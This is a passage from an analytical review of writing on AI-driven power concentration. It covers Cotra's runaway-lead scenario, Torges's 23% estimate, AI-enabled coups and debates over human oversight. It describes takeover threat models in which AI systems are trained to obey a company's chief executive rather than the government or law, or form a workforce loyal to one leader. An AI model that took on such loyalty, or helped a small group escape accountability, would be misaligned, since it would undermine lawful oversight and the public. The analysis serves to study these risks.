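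Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the harm worse. They leave out opposition that could slow or reverse it, so society moves towards catastrophe with little resistance. The objection is slightly too strong, because both works mention resistance, though mainly as something that fails or leads to more surveillance. Jedlička still sees danger, since the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

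### A company stronger than a state

Kulveit and colleagues' argument works even if AI improves slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers what could happen if it improves very fast. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would become far more valuable. If ability doubled at regular intervals, the leader's advantage would be

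2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A three-month lead would make a company's AI about 19% more capable than its rival's if ability doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month. (AI ability has no agreed unit, so the formula only illustrates the direction of the effect.)

Cotra fears that only the leading company's AI would then be good enough to defend anyone against that AI. The police and the army would depend on it, but they could not rely on it to obey the government if the company had trained it to obey the chief executive. The company might also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

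Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of such rapid progress. They argue that the outside world slows innovation even when AI research moves quickly. The same argument might apply to weapons, which people have to build and test, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, so they have not made that case. Narayanan's later exception for recursive self-improvement might also cover Cotra's scenario.

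Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but thinks a closer race would leave them less time for safety. Cotra is more interested in having governments require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check that companies complied.

The rule about selling models fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to make powerful AI widely available. They would probably be more sceptical of relying on training to make a model obey the law, because they think safety should depend mainly on defences outside the model.

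### The estimate of 23%

Stefan Torges, writing for the research group Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future (*Paths to extreme power concentration*, 2026). A group has control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilization and nobody can remove it.

The estimate has two conditions. Superintelligence must arrive by the end of the century, and AI systems must reliably do what the people controlling them intend. To get the chance that both conditions hold and such a group takes control, a reader has to multiply:

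chance of superintelligence × chance that it is then controllable × 0.23

Someone who put the first chance at 80% and the second at 50% would get a result of about 9%. They would not be 91% confident of a good future, because superintelligence that nobody could control might be even more dangerous.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which Torges gives a 2% to 10% chance. The other is a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, because a government can usually see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Cotra worries that a fast enough takeoff would remove those means.

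Torges openly relies on gut estimates, both directly and as inputs to a simple model. One input is a 70% chance that a country achieves an advantage large enough to dominate the rest of the world. If the probability of nearly every route is multiplied by this figure, halving it would roughly halve the total. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the result as a personal judgement presented as a number. The result is more useful for comparing routes than for deciding whether the true risk is 23% or 10%.

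Torges also leaves out cases where power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it, including gradual disempowerment. The 23% therefore does not measure how likely the systemic harms are to become existential on their own.

Power is still far from that concentrated. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country has more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company has as much as 1%. But extreme concentration might not require a coup. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a future in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the best material benefits, while behind the scenes a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

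### Whether AI can replace the people on whom power depends

These warnings mostly assume that AI can replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation powerful people need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) similarly argues that American presidents' power has grown before, but only within human limits that AI removes. AI could also weaken voters, because an election changes who governs only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and machines under the loser's control might not.

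Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption. They think that even if AI could one day do all of today's work, people would move on to new tasks, such as specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They expect the market to encourage this, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to rivals that let AI make faster decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a system in which a person approves every decision may lose out to a less safe one, but they believe that audits, monitoring and automatic safeguards can keep people in control at a lower cost. Researchers can test this disagreement by comparing companies that keep people in charge with those that do not.

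Gunitsky (2026) argues that a dictator who replaces officials with AI also comes to depend on the engineers who maintain it, and cannot judge their work. These engineers could delay a warning of a coup or change whom the system flags as a threat. The piece, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an article with Bruce Schneier. Russia already treats technology workers as hard to replace. When they began to leave after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized their mortgages.

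Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, so a ruler whose police relied on it could lose it suddenly. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut both models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Gunitsky's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would make a dictator secure, but it gives ordinary people little reason to feel reassured. If a few hundred engineers could bring down a ruler, they would have the leverage that millions of workers and soldiers once had. Gunitsky also assumes that AI will need such engineers for the foreseeable future, but a system that could maintain itself would not need them.

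Both sides could be right about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe decades in which AI still needs human oversight, while Torges considers any superintelligence that arrives before 2100. Gains for workers in the meantime would not rule out later harm. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse only later, shortly before machines can do everything.
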